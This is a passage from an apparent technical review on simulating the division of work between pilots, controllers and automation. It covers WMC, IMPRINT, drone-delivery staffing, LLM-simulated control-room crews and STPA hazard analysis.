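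The agents are the simplest part. They carry out the actions they receive, and the model of the work contains nearly everything about how to do so. Other air traffic simulations have usually put a pilot's behaviour in a model of the pilot and a controller's in a model of the controller. To move a task between them, a programmer has to rewrite both models, which may unintentionally change the task. In WMC, the analyst moves a task by changing the agent named next to the action. According to *Work models that compute to describe multiagent concepts of operation* (2014), agents can receive their actions while the simulation is running, so an allocation can also change mid-flight.

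The simulation models the physical world alongside the work. For Schiphol, IJtsma and colleagues gave each simulated aircraft roughly the weight and aerodynamics of a Boeing 747, then checked that their 17 actions together produced realistic approaches to the runway. A written list of tasks is not tested this way, and it is easy to leave out a task that everyone takes for granted.

An analyst can assign each action twice, once for authority and once for responsibility. If the two agents differ, WMC creates a monitoring action for the responsible agent whenever the action runs. *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations* (Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2016) describes how the software detects these cases during a run, which lets analysts compare many allocations without working out by hand who has to monitor whom. In the tiltrotor, for example, an analyst could give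 the co-pilot authority for "change sensor" and leave the pilot responsible. The software would then add a monitoring action for the pilot at every sensor change, and the log would show whether it came during a quiet minute or the landing.

In the simplest version, this monitoring action is a placeholder. It records when an agent has to check something and what information the agent needs, but the agent does not look for an error and so cannot find one. Analysts can replace the placeholder with a detailed procedure.

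The number of placeholders is only a rough guide to monitoring work. Bhattacharyya points out that nobody knows in advance when another agent will fail, so real monitoring has to continue at some level all the time. Placeholders leave out this attention between actions. The count may also overstate the work, because a controller responsible for dozens of small speed changes is unlikely to check every one.

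Analysts usually begin with perfect agents, which act instantly, make no errors and can do any number of tasks at once. This lets them find problems in the concept itself. If a perfect controller would have to handle ten aircraft in the same second, better training or displays won't solve the problem. Without this step, designers might not discover it until a late trial, and might then blame the participants.

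### Eight groups of measures

Kim, Pritchett and Feigh developed eight groups of measures for comparing allocations. Johnson's report applies them to a simulated airliner during descent and approach, with a pilot and flight deck automation as the agents.

| Group | What the simulation records |
|---|---|
| Workload | The number of actions the pilot has to perform and the time they take |
| Coherence | Whether functions that belong together go to the same agent |
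| Authority-responsibility mismatches | The number and duration of the monitoring actions they cause |
| Interruptive automation | How often the automation interrupts the pilot |
| Automation boundary conditions | Time spent in conditions the automation cannot handle, such as a descent steeper than the aircraft can fly |
| Human adaptation to context | Whether the pilot can change ways of working to suit the situation |
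| Stability of the work environment | How unpredictable the pilot's upcoming work is |
| Mission performance | Thrust used, time to land, and air traffic restrictions violated |

WMC counts taskload, the amount of work that reaches a person. Workload is how demanding the person finds that work, and Johnson uses taskload only to predict it. The two can differ because a pilot may find one unfamiliar decision harder than twenty routine settings.

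Johnson compared four allocations, from "highly automated" to "mostly manual". He simulated each in an ordinary descent and three disturbed ones, in which the controller cleared the descent late, the controller changed the route, or there was an unexpected tailwind. With three ways of working for the pilot and three limits on how much the pilot could do at once, this made 144 combinations. Testing that many with real crews would take a very long time.

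Some measures apply only in certain scenarios. One of Johnson's measures of boundary conditions is the time an aircraft spends more than 400 feet from its planned vertical path. After a change of route, the planned path no longer applies, so Johnson had to leave those flights out of the comparison. Changing an allocation can also make a measure inapplicable. For example, "time taken to answer the co-pilot" can't be measured if the co-pilot no longer asks questions.

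### Twenty-five ways to share an arrival

The ten-allocation study of Schiphol varied only authority and left out monitoring. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (IJtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) varied responsibility as well. It simulated three flight crews and one air traffic controller. One aircraft arrives from the west and two from the east, 60 seconds apart, and the two streams merge for the same runway. As in the earlier study, there is also an abnormal version, in which the western aircraft has to land first.

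The researchers grouped the actions into eight functional blocks and defined five ways to divide them between the crews and the controller. Each division after the first gives the crews all the blocks they had in the previous one, plus some more.

| Blocks the crews have | Blocks added |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the controller has all eight |
| 3 | Vertical profile control, aircraft configuration, lateral control |
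| 4 | Speed control |
| 5 | Lateral profile management |
| 8 | Vertical profile management, speed management, handling of abnormal situations |

They applied these five divisions separately to authority and responsibility, and simulated all 25 resulting allocations. Because the crews always gain blocks in the same order, the number of mismatched blocks is the difference between the number the crews perform and the number they are responsible for. The next table shows that difference and which agent has to monitor.

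| Crews perform | Crews responsible for 0 | for 3 | for 4 | for 5 | for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3, crews | 4, crews | 5, crews | 8, crews |
| 3 | 3, controller | 0 | 1, crews | 2, crews | 5, crews |
| 4 | 4, controller | 1, controller | 0 | 1, crews | 4, crews |
| 5 | 5, controller | 2, controller | 1, controller | 0 | 3, crews |
| 8 | 8, controller | 5, controller | 4, controller | 3, controller | 0 |

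Only the five allocations on the diagonal have no mismatch. In the bottom left corner, the crews do everything and the controller is responsible for everything, so the controller has to monitor all eight blocks. In the top right corner, the controller does everything and the crews have to monitor all eight blocks. If we count each block once for the agent who performs it and once more if another agent has to monitor it, the team has eight blocks of work in each allocation on the diagonal and sixteen in each of these two corners.

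In one of the 25 cases, the controller has to monitor only one block, speed control, which the crews perform but are not responsible for. The crews are responsible for the other three blocks they perform. Even so, the controller's log contains three periods of heavy monitoring, which begin 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the simulation. The controller also has a peak of other work between 350 and 480 seconds. The third period of monitoring starts just as this peak ends, so a small change in the timing of the arrivals could make the two overlap.

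In the text, IJtsma and colleagues identify this case as the one just described, but the chart's caption reverses the two numbers, so that the crews perform three blocks and are responsible for four. The text must be right, because in the caption's version the crews would do the monitoring and the controller would have none to do.

### Responsibility and the total demand on an agent

The main result from IJtsma and colleagues is that responsibility influenced the total demand on each agent (its own tasks plus its monitoring) more than authority did.

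The table shows why responsibility matters. Suppose the controller is responsible for all eight blocks. If the crews perform none of them, the controller performs all eight. If the crews perform five, the controller performs three and monitors the other five, and so still has eight blocks to attend to. A designer who looked only at authority would conclude that handing over five blocks had relieved the controller of more than half the work.

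It is less clear why responsibility should matter *more* than authority. If performing an action and monitoring it each count once, an agent's total is the number of blocks it performs, is responsible for, or both. Swapping authority and responsibility does not change that number, so by this count the two matter equally. For example, a controller who performs four blocks and monitors one has the same total as a controller who performs five and monitors none.

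The difference must therefore come from how often monitoring occurs in the simulation or from how the researchers counted it. They do not explain the difference, but one possible reason comes from the ten-allocation study, where the researchers left three frequently repeated calculations, including the distance to the next waypoint, out of the task counts. If they did the same in the later study but counted the monitoring that these calculations caused, a monitored block would add more to an agent's total than a performed one. Design teams can safely conclude that taskload estimates have to include responsibility. The claim that responsibility outweighs authority needs confirmation from a model with a more realistic account of monitoring.

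### Information that has to pass between agents

WMC also logs each time one agent needs information that another has produced. IJtsma and colleagues separated the information transfers due to monitoring from those due to the tasks themselves.

Transfers for monitoring rose and fell with the mismatches. Transfers for the tasks were low when one side performed everything, because an agent who does all the work does not need to ask anyone for results. They were highest when the crews and the controller shared the work about equally. A designer who divides the work evenly to spare a busy controller may therefore create more communication.

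IJtsma and colleagues found that the coherence of an allocation can have a pronounced effect on how much information agents need from each other. The tenth allocation in the earlier study deliberately split up related actions to test the effect of incoherence. When an aircraft needs priority, the ground calculates the distances to the point where the streams merge, the aircraft use these distances to determine the landing order, and the ground uses that order to assign a lead aircraft. Information crosses between air and ground twice, although either side could have done all three steps.

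The simulation treats each transfer as instant and correct, but in a real operation it might be a data message that no one notices or a radio call on a busy frequency. Designers can use the counts to see where they will need a reliable link, but the counts do not distinguish a transfer that software can make on its own from one that interrupts a pilot.

### Monitoring that can fail

The placeholder monitoring in the Schiphol study cannot fail, because there is nothing to detect. Pritchett's group at Pennsylvania State University used WMC to study monitoring in which there is something to detect. Neogi and colleagues describe the operation, a service that delivers cookies with small drones. The remote operator cannot see the drones, and several operators may share the work and hand drones to each other.

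In the simulation, a fleet of five vehicles flew 30 missions (60 flights) with a hidden fault, a degraded battery. The researchers varied how information was spread across the team and when monitoring took place. No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly, and accuracy depended on which agent had which information and when that agent checked.

An operator who checks batteries before takeoff could miss one that looks healthy at rest but drains too fast in flight. An operator who sees the charge falling but doesn't know how heavy the package is could wrongly attribute the drain to its weight. After a handover, the new operator might not know that the same vehicle came back with a low battery an hour earlier. In each case, somebody is monitoring the battery, so counting monitoring actions would make the team seem to have it covered.

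In a what-if analysis, therefore, adding a monitor is not enough to make up for a mismatch. The analyst also has to specify what information the monitor receives and when, then test whether that is enough to reveal the fault. The study cannot show how often a real delivery service would miss a bad battery, because it covers only sixty simulated flights with one kind of fault, and real operators would also get tired or distracted.

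In the simulation by Pritchett's group, accuracy changed with how information was distributed and when the checks took place. At least some of the missed faults must therefore have come from how the researchers had arranged the work, which designers can change. This bears on the dispute over whether people are bad at monitoring by nature. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) reports a speech in which Pritchett said people are fundamentally bad at monitoring rare failures and criticised today's designs for making them responsible for it.

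### When an aircraft loses contact with its pilot

Some role changes happen because something breaks. If a remotely piloted air taxi loses its radio link, the pilot cannot direct or monitor the aircraft, so it has to choose its own route. *Computational Simulation of Distributed Work as a Discovery Tool for Envisioning Future Operations*, by Abhinay Paladugu, Alicia Fernandes and Martijn IJtsma, simulates this case. The Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab (CSEL) at Ohio State University published it in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2025.

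Their method has three phases. In the first, analysts turn written plans into a model they can run. The CSEL researchers drew on plans for city air traffic from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the companies Boeing and Wisk, and on conversations with engineers. Since no such service exists yet, they used experts' best guesses of how long each task would take.

In the second phase, analysts write the scenarios and decide which versions of the plan to compare. Five aircraft fly between landing sites, called vertiports, around Dallas. Two have remote pilots and three have pilots on board. One of the remotely piloted aircraft, Helio, loses its link in flight. The plans left two questions open, and the researchers tried two answers to each:

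- Helio either continues on its approved route or diverts to another vertiport.
- The other aircraft either keep to their routes and look out for conflicts, or change their routes to make room.

This gave four versions, which they compared with a flight on which nothing goes wrong.

In the third phase, analysts run the simulation to check whether the plan works at all, how the versions compare, and under what conditions the plan fails.

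The plan to divert Helio and reroute the others did not work as written. An aircraft called Vista was supposed to wait at a certain point while Helio passed in front, but Vista's pilot, its fleet operator, the traffic service and the vertiport all had to agree first. Vista kept flying while they negotiated, and by the time they agreed, it had left the stretch of its route where it was supposed to wait. The aircraft could then have come too close together at the vertiport, and Vista had to break off its landing. The plan had looked fine on paper because the written version did not show the aircraft moving during the negotiation. The researchers concluded that any new route has to start from where the aircraft will be when the negotiation ends, so planners need to set a minimum time for negotiating. Nobody had yet defined one for these flights.

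In the comparison, rerouting the other aircraft made several agents busier. The version in which Helio diverted and the others responded produced at least seven peaks in taskload. When Helio continued on its route and the others did not respond, there was less work, but an aircraft that nobody could control stayed in the air longer. The researchers suggest that continuing on the original route may be better in heavy traffic, because that route is already clear of the others and a diversion can force one aircraft after another to replan.

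Helio's own remote pilot had the same number of peaks in all four versions. When the other aircraft responded, the traffic service, the vertiport and the pilot of the other remotely piloted aircraft had additional peaks. So did one pilot on board another aircraft, and which pilot depended on whether Helio diverted. A study of only the pilot who lost the link would have missed these additional peaks. But the number of peaks is a poor measure of how hard the work would be. The researchers counted a peak wherever the 60-second average was higher than just before and after, so a small rise counts as much as a large one.

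The most serious problem appeared when the researchers moved the failure to 420 seconds, shortly before the point at which Helio's position determines which vertiport it will divert to. Helio turned and began its landing while its pilot was still confirming that the link had failed. It entered the vertiport's airspace before the vertiport had been told about the failure, and came too close to Vista, which was already approaching to land and again had to break off its landing. The researchers call this a coordination surprise, because one part of the team acts on a change that another part has not heard about.

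Every agent in this scenario did its job. The trouble arose because the automation followed its instructions faster than the people around it could find out what had happened. Designers could make the people faster or the automation slower. But if the aircraft waits too long, it may miss its chance to divert safely, and if it acts too soon, a false alarm can disrupt everyone else. The researchers also suggest making the automation more predictable, so that a vertiport could work out where Helio will go without waiting for a message.

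### Searching for a good allocation

The 25 allocations at Schiphol are a small sample of those possible. With eight blocks and two sides, there are 256 ways to assign authority and 256 ways to assign responsibility, or 65,536 combinations. Assigning the 17 actions individually would give 131,072 ways to assign authority alone. Bhattacharyya therefore used an optimisation method to search for good allocations.

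He represented the operation as a network. Each action is a node, and two actions have a link if one uses a resource that the other sets. The link has a weight that reflects how much information passes between them. An allocation divides the network into an air cluster and a ground cluster, and information has to travel between agents wherever a link crosses from one cluster to the other. If *w(i, j)* is the weight of the link between actions *i* and *j*, the search looks for the division that minimises

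*T* = the sum of *w(i, j)* over all pairs in which *i* and *j* are in different clusters.

Suppose there are four actions, joined by links whose weights are invented for this example. A link of weight 10 connects calculating the distance to a waypoint with setting the heading. A link of weight 8 connects calculating the speed that keeps the right interval with setting the airspeed. A link of weight 2 connects setting the heading with setting the airspeed. Each side has to take two actions.

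| One side takes | The other side takes | *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and heading | Interval speed and airspeed | 2 |
| Distance and interval speed | Heading and airspeed | 18 |
| Distance and airspeed | Heading and interval speed | 20 |

The best division assigns each calculation to the agent that performs the action using it. This division is also coherent, but it was found by arithmetic rather than by a designer's judgment about which tasks belong together.

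Without the rule that each side takes two actions, the search would give everything to one side, which makes *T* zero and may overload that side. Bhattacharyya therefore limited the taskload of each cluster. He also fixed the allocation of responsibility before each search and added the resulting monitoring actions to the network, with their own links. If the controller remains responsible, giving all tasks to the crews no longer makes *T* zero, because the controller needs information about every task.

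He also ran the opposite search, for the allocations with the most information transfer. The two results mark the ends of the range, so a design team could see how much it might gain by changing its allocation.

This kind of search can improve only what is in its formula, and *T* does not include safety. Bhattacharyya notes that designers sometimes create a mismatch on purpose, so that a second agent can catch the first one's errors. The two agents must exchange information for this cross-check, and the search counts that exchange against an allocation. If the search could also choose who is responsible, it could reduce the exchange by removing the cross-check. Fixing responsibility in advance prevents this, but designers must then decide without the search's help which checks are worth having.

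*T* is also a total for the whole flight, but a taskload limit has to hold at every moment, as Bhattacharyya says in his requirements. There should be a lower limit too, because people with too little to do lose track of what is going on. An allocation that does well in the network analysis therefore still needs a run in the simulation, to check in the log whether tasks pile up.

*A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation* uses search and simulation to choose allocations that change during the work. The method lists every possible allocation for a team, simulates the team under these allocations by trial and error, and selects the best one for each situation, taking into account physical conditions, available information and the person's mental workload. The example is a person working with a fleet of drones that deliver supplies after a disaster. Adaptive allocation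 could relieve the person when work piles up, but the person has to notice and remember each change, and a fair comparison would count that work against the adaptive scheme.

### How far the results can be trusted

Simulations with perfect agents are better at finding flaws than at showing that a design is sound. A plan that fails when everybody acts instantly and makes no errors will usually also fail with slower, less reliable people, and a plan that succeeds in simulation may still fail with them. But people adapt. A controller at the vertiport who saw Helio turn might guess what had happened and wave off the other aircraft before any message arrived. The simulated vertiport does only what the model specifies, so some of the failures it reveals might not occur in practice. A design team can treat such a failure as a reason to look closer and ask operators what they would do.

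The simulations do not give accident rates either. To estimate a rate, analysts would need to know how often links fail, how often people make each kind of error, and how often the traffic is arranged so that these matter. The CSEL researchers chose the moment at 420 seconds because it was difficult. Their result shows that a coordination surprise can happen under the plan, but not how often. CSEL therefore presents the method as a way to discover how a system might behave, not to validate the system.

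The results also depend on details that early plans leave out. The vertiport in the Helio scenario hears about the failure in time only if

*confirmation time + notification time < time until Helio reaches the vertiport's airspace.*

The left side consists of the experts' guesses. If they were too pessimistic, the surprise may disappear, and if they were too optimistic, it may occur much further from the decision point. Bhattacharyya's complaint about relying on experts in untried operations also applies to the simulation. Analysts can therefore repeat the run with shorter and longer times. If the surprise occurs across the whole plausible range, the guesses matter little. If it occurs in only part of the range, the team knows which times to measure in a trial.

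Writing the model can be useful even before anyone runs it. The written plans for air taxis could leave open how surrounding traffic should respond to an aircraft without a link, but a simulation cannot start until someone answers that question. An analyst may answer it with a convenient assumption that later readers mistake for part of the plan. The CSEL researchers listed the assumptions they needed to run the model so that designers could confirm or reject each one.

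Few of these studies compare their predictions with what happens when people do the work. Johnson's recommendations for future research include stronger validation of the eight groups of measures and a more detailed model of the human agent.

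## Simulating people with limited capacity

In WMC, an extra task never makes a perfect agent late, but people have limited time and attention. When the simulated person has these limits too, a transferred task may delay or displace other work, so the analyst has to compare lateness, omissions and errors as well as task counts. People also vary in how long they take over a task, so the program draws each task time at random from a distribution. Analysts therefore run every allocation many times, preferably with the same random seeds, so that chance does not favour one allocation.

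### How a workload score is computed

IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool) is a simulation program from the US Army Research Laboratory. The analyst describes the work as a network of tasks and gives each task a range of durations and a workload value for each kind of effort, such as seeing or thinking. At every moment, the program adds up the workload values of the tasks in progress.

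Suppose the tiltrotor pilot flies a 60-second approach. For 15 of those seconds the pilot is also talking to a controller, and for 10 of those 15 the pilot is answering the co-pilot's sensor alert as well. The values below are invented, and a total of 60 or more counts as overload.

| Task | Seeing | Hearing and speaking | Thinking | Hands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the approach | 12 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
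| Talk to the controller | 0 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 18 |
| Answer the alert | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The score is 30 while the pilot only flies, 48 during the radio call, and 64 when all three tasks overlap. The average over the minute is (30 × 60 + 18 × 15 + 16 × 10) / 60, or about 37. The pilot is overloaded during the ten-second overlap even though this average looks comfortable, so an analyst needs the peak as well.

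If the co-pilot switches sensors by itself, the alert disappears and the peak falls to 48. But the pilot now has to read a notice and check the new position. If these tasks together also score 16, the peak returns to 64.

### Moving a task in the model

Goodman, Miller and Rusnock (2015), in *Incorporating Automation*, studied this problem using a tablet game called Space Navigator. Coloured spaceships appear at the edge of the screen, and the player draws a route from each one to the planet of the same colour, avoiding collisions and no-fly zones. The researchers set out the player's work in an activity diagram, a flow chart with a separate lane for each actor, and copied it into IMPRINT. They then gave the computer the first half of the job, choosing which ship to deal with next, and modelled the result in three ways.

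| Version | What the computer does | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Scans the whole screen, chooses a ship, draws its route |
| Direct reallocation | Chooses the ship | Draws the route |
| Handover | Chooses the ship and signals which one and why | Reads the signal, looks at the area around that ship, draws the route |
| Supervision | The same as in handover | The same as in handover, and also scans the screen to check the choice |

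In direct reallocation, the first-order model, the analyst assigns some actions to the computer and deletes their workload. This takes a few clicks in IMPRINT, but the resulting game is unplayable because the player has to draw a route without knowing which ship needs one or why. In the manual game, the player learned both by scanning the screen.

The handover version adds the missing message. It can still save work because the player looks at only part of the screen, but the player can no longer tell whether the computer chose the right ship. A player who remains responsible for the choice has to keep scanning. In the supervision version, this player performs as many actions as in the manual game. The predicted saving therefore depends on how much the player relies on the computer. Goodman and colleagues inferred this from the actions in each diagram and published no workload scores for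 the four versions.

### Players who changed their own role

*Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance* (Goodman, Miller and colleagues, 2016) analysed scores from games that 36 people played with and without an automated agent. If a ship went two seconds without a route, the agent drew a straight line to the correct planet, ignoring obstacles. The researchers expected people to keep drawing routes and to leave the agent only the ships they could not get to.

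| Average per five-minute game | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First routes drawn by the player | 126 | 23 |
| Routes redrawn by the player | 22 | 44 |
| Score | 5,802 | 8,043 |

The players had become supervisors, who let the agent draw first and then corrected it. They did this because a player needed 2.6 seconds per ship on average, and a new ship appeared every two seconds. Nobody had assigned them this role, so an analysis that fixed the allocation in advance would have overestimated how much they drew about fivefold.

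The researchers then built an IMPRINT model in which the simulated player decides whether to draw a route or wait for the agent. They fitted the chance of waiting to the number of ships on screen in the recorded games. They had no data on how this chance changed with the agent's delay, so they assumed it changed linearly. The model predicted that people would draw between 2% and 20% of first routes if the agent was about as fast as they were or faster, and between 50% and 95% if it was much slower. It also predicted that a slower agent would increase workload and lower the score.

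Goodman (2016), in *Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams*, tested these predictions on 20 new players at five delays, from 0.1 to 11.6 seconds. Few models of role changes have had such a test. R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, was 0.99 for routes drawn by people, 0.78 for the game score and 0.75 for redrawn routes. A high R² is easier to get with only five delays to match, and the model's game scores were too high at every delay. Even so, the results gave good support for the assumed straight line.

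The players fell into two groups, which the averages did not show. At a delay of 2.6 seconds, a minority shared the first routes about equally with the agent, 75 to 74, while for everyone else the agent drew 139 of about 150. A model of the average player describes neither group, and its results varied much less from game to game than those of real people. A design team worried about rare failures would want to simulate both kinds of player.

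Workload remained the least certain output. The model added up task values, whereas the players filled in a questionnaire, and Goodman and colleagues could not compare the two scales directly. They relied on an expert's judgement that the model's values were reasonable.

### Delaying and delegating

An air traffic controller with too much to do can also pass a task on. *Simulating Task Sharing with Delegation for Autonomy and Authority* (Lee and Bass, 2015) models an agent that can execute, delay or delegate an assigned task, depending on how many tasks it can handle at once and on other attributes. A companion paper, *Simulating Human Performance of Task Sharing* (Lee, Fitzick and Bass), applies such a model to a controller who can delegate to flight crews. Changing the controller's capacity changed how busy the agents were. Delegation spread the taskwork among more agents and created teamwork.

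Simulating limited capacity lets a what-if analysis show the effects of delaying or delegating tasks. In a hypothetical case, a controller can handle two tasks at once, and three tasks of 20 seconds each arrive together. If the controller delays the third task, it starts 20 seconds late, which is harmless for a routine change of radio frequency but too late for a spacing instruction that an aircraft needs within 15 seconds. If the controller delegates the task to a crew, the crew needs a briefing, which the controller has no capacity left to give.

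If the controller stays responsible for the task, delegation also creates a mismatch that the original allocation doesn't have. The mismatch occurs only in busy periods, so an analyst who examines only the planned allocation will miss it. The simulation log therefore has to record who actually performed each task.

The controller's capacity is an input to the simulation, and changing the limit from three tasks to two can determine whether a concept works. Unless someone has measured that capacity for this kind of work, analysts should test several values, as Johnson did with three limits for the simulated pilot.

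### One pilot and many delivery drones

What-if questions are often about staffing. Wing, a drone delivery company, wants to know how many drones one pilot can supervise. Its drones fly themselves and respond to most events without help, so the pilot mainly watches the drones, the weather and other air traffic, and pauses deliveries if necessary.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, a joint project of Oregon State University and Wing, modelled this job in IMPRINT Pro and then measured six Wing pilots doing it with simulated drones. IMPRINT Pro normally adds the same workload for every extra aircraft. The researchers thought this unrealistic for drones that need no individual attention, and replaced it with

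*w* = *a*(1 + *r* ln *n*),

where *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone, *n* is the number of drones in the air, and *r* sets how fast workload grows. They set *r* to 0.5, drawing on earlier projects. With this value, 29 drones give 2.7*a* and 76 drones give 3.2*a*, an increase of 18%. The original method would have multiplied the monitoring workload by 2.6.

The trials lasted an hour and included ordinary flying, encounters with one and then two crewed aircraft, and a change to bad weather.

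| Average workload | About 27 to 31 drones | About 76 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Model, whole trial | 78 | 92 |
| Model, ordinary flying | 67 | 81 |
| Model, one crewed aircraft | 82 | 102 |
| Model, two crewed aircraft | 102 | 119 |
| Model, bad weather | 85 | 98 |
| Pilots' sensors, whole trial | 29 | 29 |

In the model, one crewed aircraft added about as much workload as 45 more drones, and two added more than twice as much. The abstract of *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the number of aircraft had a small effect and that other cognitive and visual demands caused the changes in workload.

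The model shows a small effect partly because the researchers assumed a formula in which workload grows slowly. Independent evidence comes from the pilots, who wore eye trackers, chest straps and other sensors from which an algorithm estimated workload. Their scores hardly changed with the number of drones and stayed far below the overload threshold of 60, although the model had put every condition above it. The model treated two crewed aircraft as separate jobs and added their workloads, but the pilots' workload was no higher with two than with one. The scales may also differ, since the sensor scale stops at 100 and the model's does not. The predicted levels are therefore of little use for staffing, and the model's ranking of events also needs checking.

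Six pilots are too few to support Adams and colleagues' claim that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. Every pilot also flew the larger fleet second, so practice with the smaller one could have hidden some effect of the extra drones. Several pilots said the first session felt harder because they did not know what to expect.

The study still gives good reason not to treat the number of drones per pilot as the main variable in staffing what-ifs. If a company splits 76 drones between two pilots, each pilot's monitoring workload falls by only 11% according to the formula, and both may have to watch the same weather and crewed aircraft. Dividing the airspace, or assigning one person to watch the weather, might help more. The analysis also needs a measure of what pilots notice. A few pilots still had not paused deliveries minutes after the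 weather report turned bad, probably because they had not seen the change, and a low workload score would not show that they had missed it.

### Error probabilities

A safety assessment may need the probability that someone makes a mistake, which a workload score does not provide. Human reliability analysis estimates this probability, particularly for nuclear plants. Its usual methods start with a baseline error probability for a task and multiply it by factors for conditions such as time pressure and poor procedures.

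Suppose the standard probability of an error is 1 in 1,000, time pressure multiplies it by 10, and a poor procedure multiplies it by 2. The result is 1 in 50. If a role change removes the time pressure, the result is 1 in 500. An analyst can take that factor of 10 from a published table, but until people have tried the new allocation, the analyst can only judge whether it removes the pressure. The same change may add a monitoring task with its own error probability.

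These methods also treat each operator separately. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEAM-SimHRA* that the methods leave out how crews fail together, for instance when a junior operator defers to a supervisor who is wrong. They instead simulate a crew made up of language models.

### Language models as a control room crew

TEAM-SimHRA simulates three operators using the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. Each operator has a written role that covers its knowledge, responsibilities, rank, and how it tends to behave under stress. In each round, the program describes what the plant is doing, and the operators respond in order of rank after reading everything the crew has said so far. Afterwards, a separate agent run by the same language model reads the dialogue and scores it on five measures, including how long the crew took to find the right diagnosis or action, how far it suppressed doubts,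 and what share of its procedural decisions were wrong.

Xiao and colleagues compared the results with two nuclear accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew misread the state of the reactor for about 138 minutes. At Chernobyl in 1986, the crew continued a dangerous test under pressure from a senior engineer. A run passed only if it met every criterion the researchers had drawn from the historical record.

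| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 20 |
| Runs with a complete set of scores | 23 | 19 |
| Runs that passed | 10 (43.5%) | 10 (52.6%) |
| Delay in passing runs | 134.8 minutes (actual: 138) | No recovery (actual: none) |
| Suppression of doubts | 100% | 100% |

All the failures came from the share of wrong procedural decisions, which ranged from 0% to 100% in both scenarios. The researchers attribute this to unreliable scoring and consider the crew's behaviour sound. They may be right, but the error rate is the figure closest to what a reliability analyst needs, and it is unusable until the scoring improves.

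The close match on delay is weaker evidence than it appears. A hidden moderator, also run by DeepSeek-V3.2, checked each round against the historical record. If a simulated operator reached the right diagnosis too early or challenged a superior too boldly, the moderator sent it a private correction before the next round. The moderator was active in every run. In pilot runs without it, the operators tended to solve the problem sooner than the real crew had. The moderator therefore partly caused both the 135-minute delay and the perfect suppression of doubts. The roles also carry the names of the real operators, and the model's training data very probably includes accounts of both accidents.

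This matters even more for a what-if analysis. A design team might ask whether the crew would have recovered sooner if a junior operator had had the authority to act alone. The moderator would have no historical record of that crew to work from. Without a moderator, the simulated operators are likely to reason better than tired people surrounded by alarms, so a risky allocation of authority could look safe. Xiao and colleagues did not test a changed allocation, and they used only one language model.

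### Other simulated human-AI teams

The US defence research agency DARPA asked for proposals for a programme called EMHAT in January 2024 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Industry asked for modeling and simulation to evaluate artificial intelligence*, 2024). DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* describes a plan to use generative AI to create "digital twins" of varied human teammates and have these twins work with AI systems. The two measures are how much of the task the team completes relative to a baseline and how well the AI adapts to its simulated partners.

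The programme has produced several papers and demonstrations. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studied how to model trust with digital twins. The FAIS Lab (2025) ran about 700 simulated search and rescue missions, each with two digital twins and one AI agent, and found that the AI's reliability and the twins' readiness to trust it were critical to success. The researchers gave the twins that readiness, so the finding applies to people only if real rescuers extend and withdraw trust in the same way. *VirTLab-Eval* (2025) acknowledges that accurately simulating interactions between people and AI remains a significant challenge.

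Volkova's *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks* describes a newer simulation in the form of a what-if analysis. Three language-model agents fly a reconnaissance drone as pilot, navigator and photographer, and Volkova changes one factor at a time, such as the AI's autonomy or the operator's expertise. Greater autonomy moved the risk of missing an anomaly and the risk of inadequate supervision in opposite directions, a trade-off that a single overall safety score would hide. However, only three of 22 comparisons were tested for significance, and those concerned fuel and communications, not the division of work. Volkova reports no comparison with human crews.

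Outside safety work, DAPLab, a group at Columbia University, built digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins captured relative differences between people but were poor at predicting individuals, and richer descriptions of a person made the results more skewed. A what-if analysis needs relative differences, but answering survey questions is very different from running a reactor during an emergency.

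A fairer test of a simulated crew would use a simulator exercise whose results nobody has published. Researchers would run the simulated crew under two allocations, without a moderator, and record which errors it made and when. Real operators would then do the same exercise under both allocations. If the language models missed the same cues as the operators, and the change of allocation shifted the errors in the same direction, a design team would have grounds to use the models for untried allocations.

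## Hazard analysis of shared control

Proofs and simulations cover only the situations that somebody put into the model. Analysts can work out which situations to include by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed it since 2004. Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. STPA therefore suits role changes. When a task passes from a pilot to an automated co-pilot, usually nothing in the aircraft is broken, but the agents now depend on each other in new ways.

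Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander extended its legs during the descent, as planned. This shook the sensors in its footpads, which sent the computer a brief signal, and the computer shut down the descent engines. The lander hit the surface at about 80 km/h, although every part had worked within its specification.

### From losses to constraints

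Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to passengers, and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. Suppose the tiltrotor is approaching a landing pad with a damaged vehicle on it. One hazard is that the aircraft lands on an obstructed pad.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers can be people or machines, and one can supervise another. Downward arrows show control actions, which are commands such as "break off the landing". Upward arrows show feedback, such as the pilot's view of the pad. Each controller has a process model, its current picture of what it controls. The Mars lander's computer had a wrong process model, because it registered a touchdown while the lander was still in the air.

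The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that a command is unsafe only in a particular context. Analysts therefore look for contexts in which each command could cause a hazard in any of four ways.

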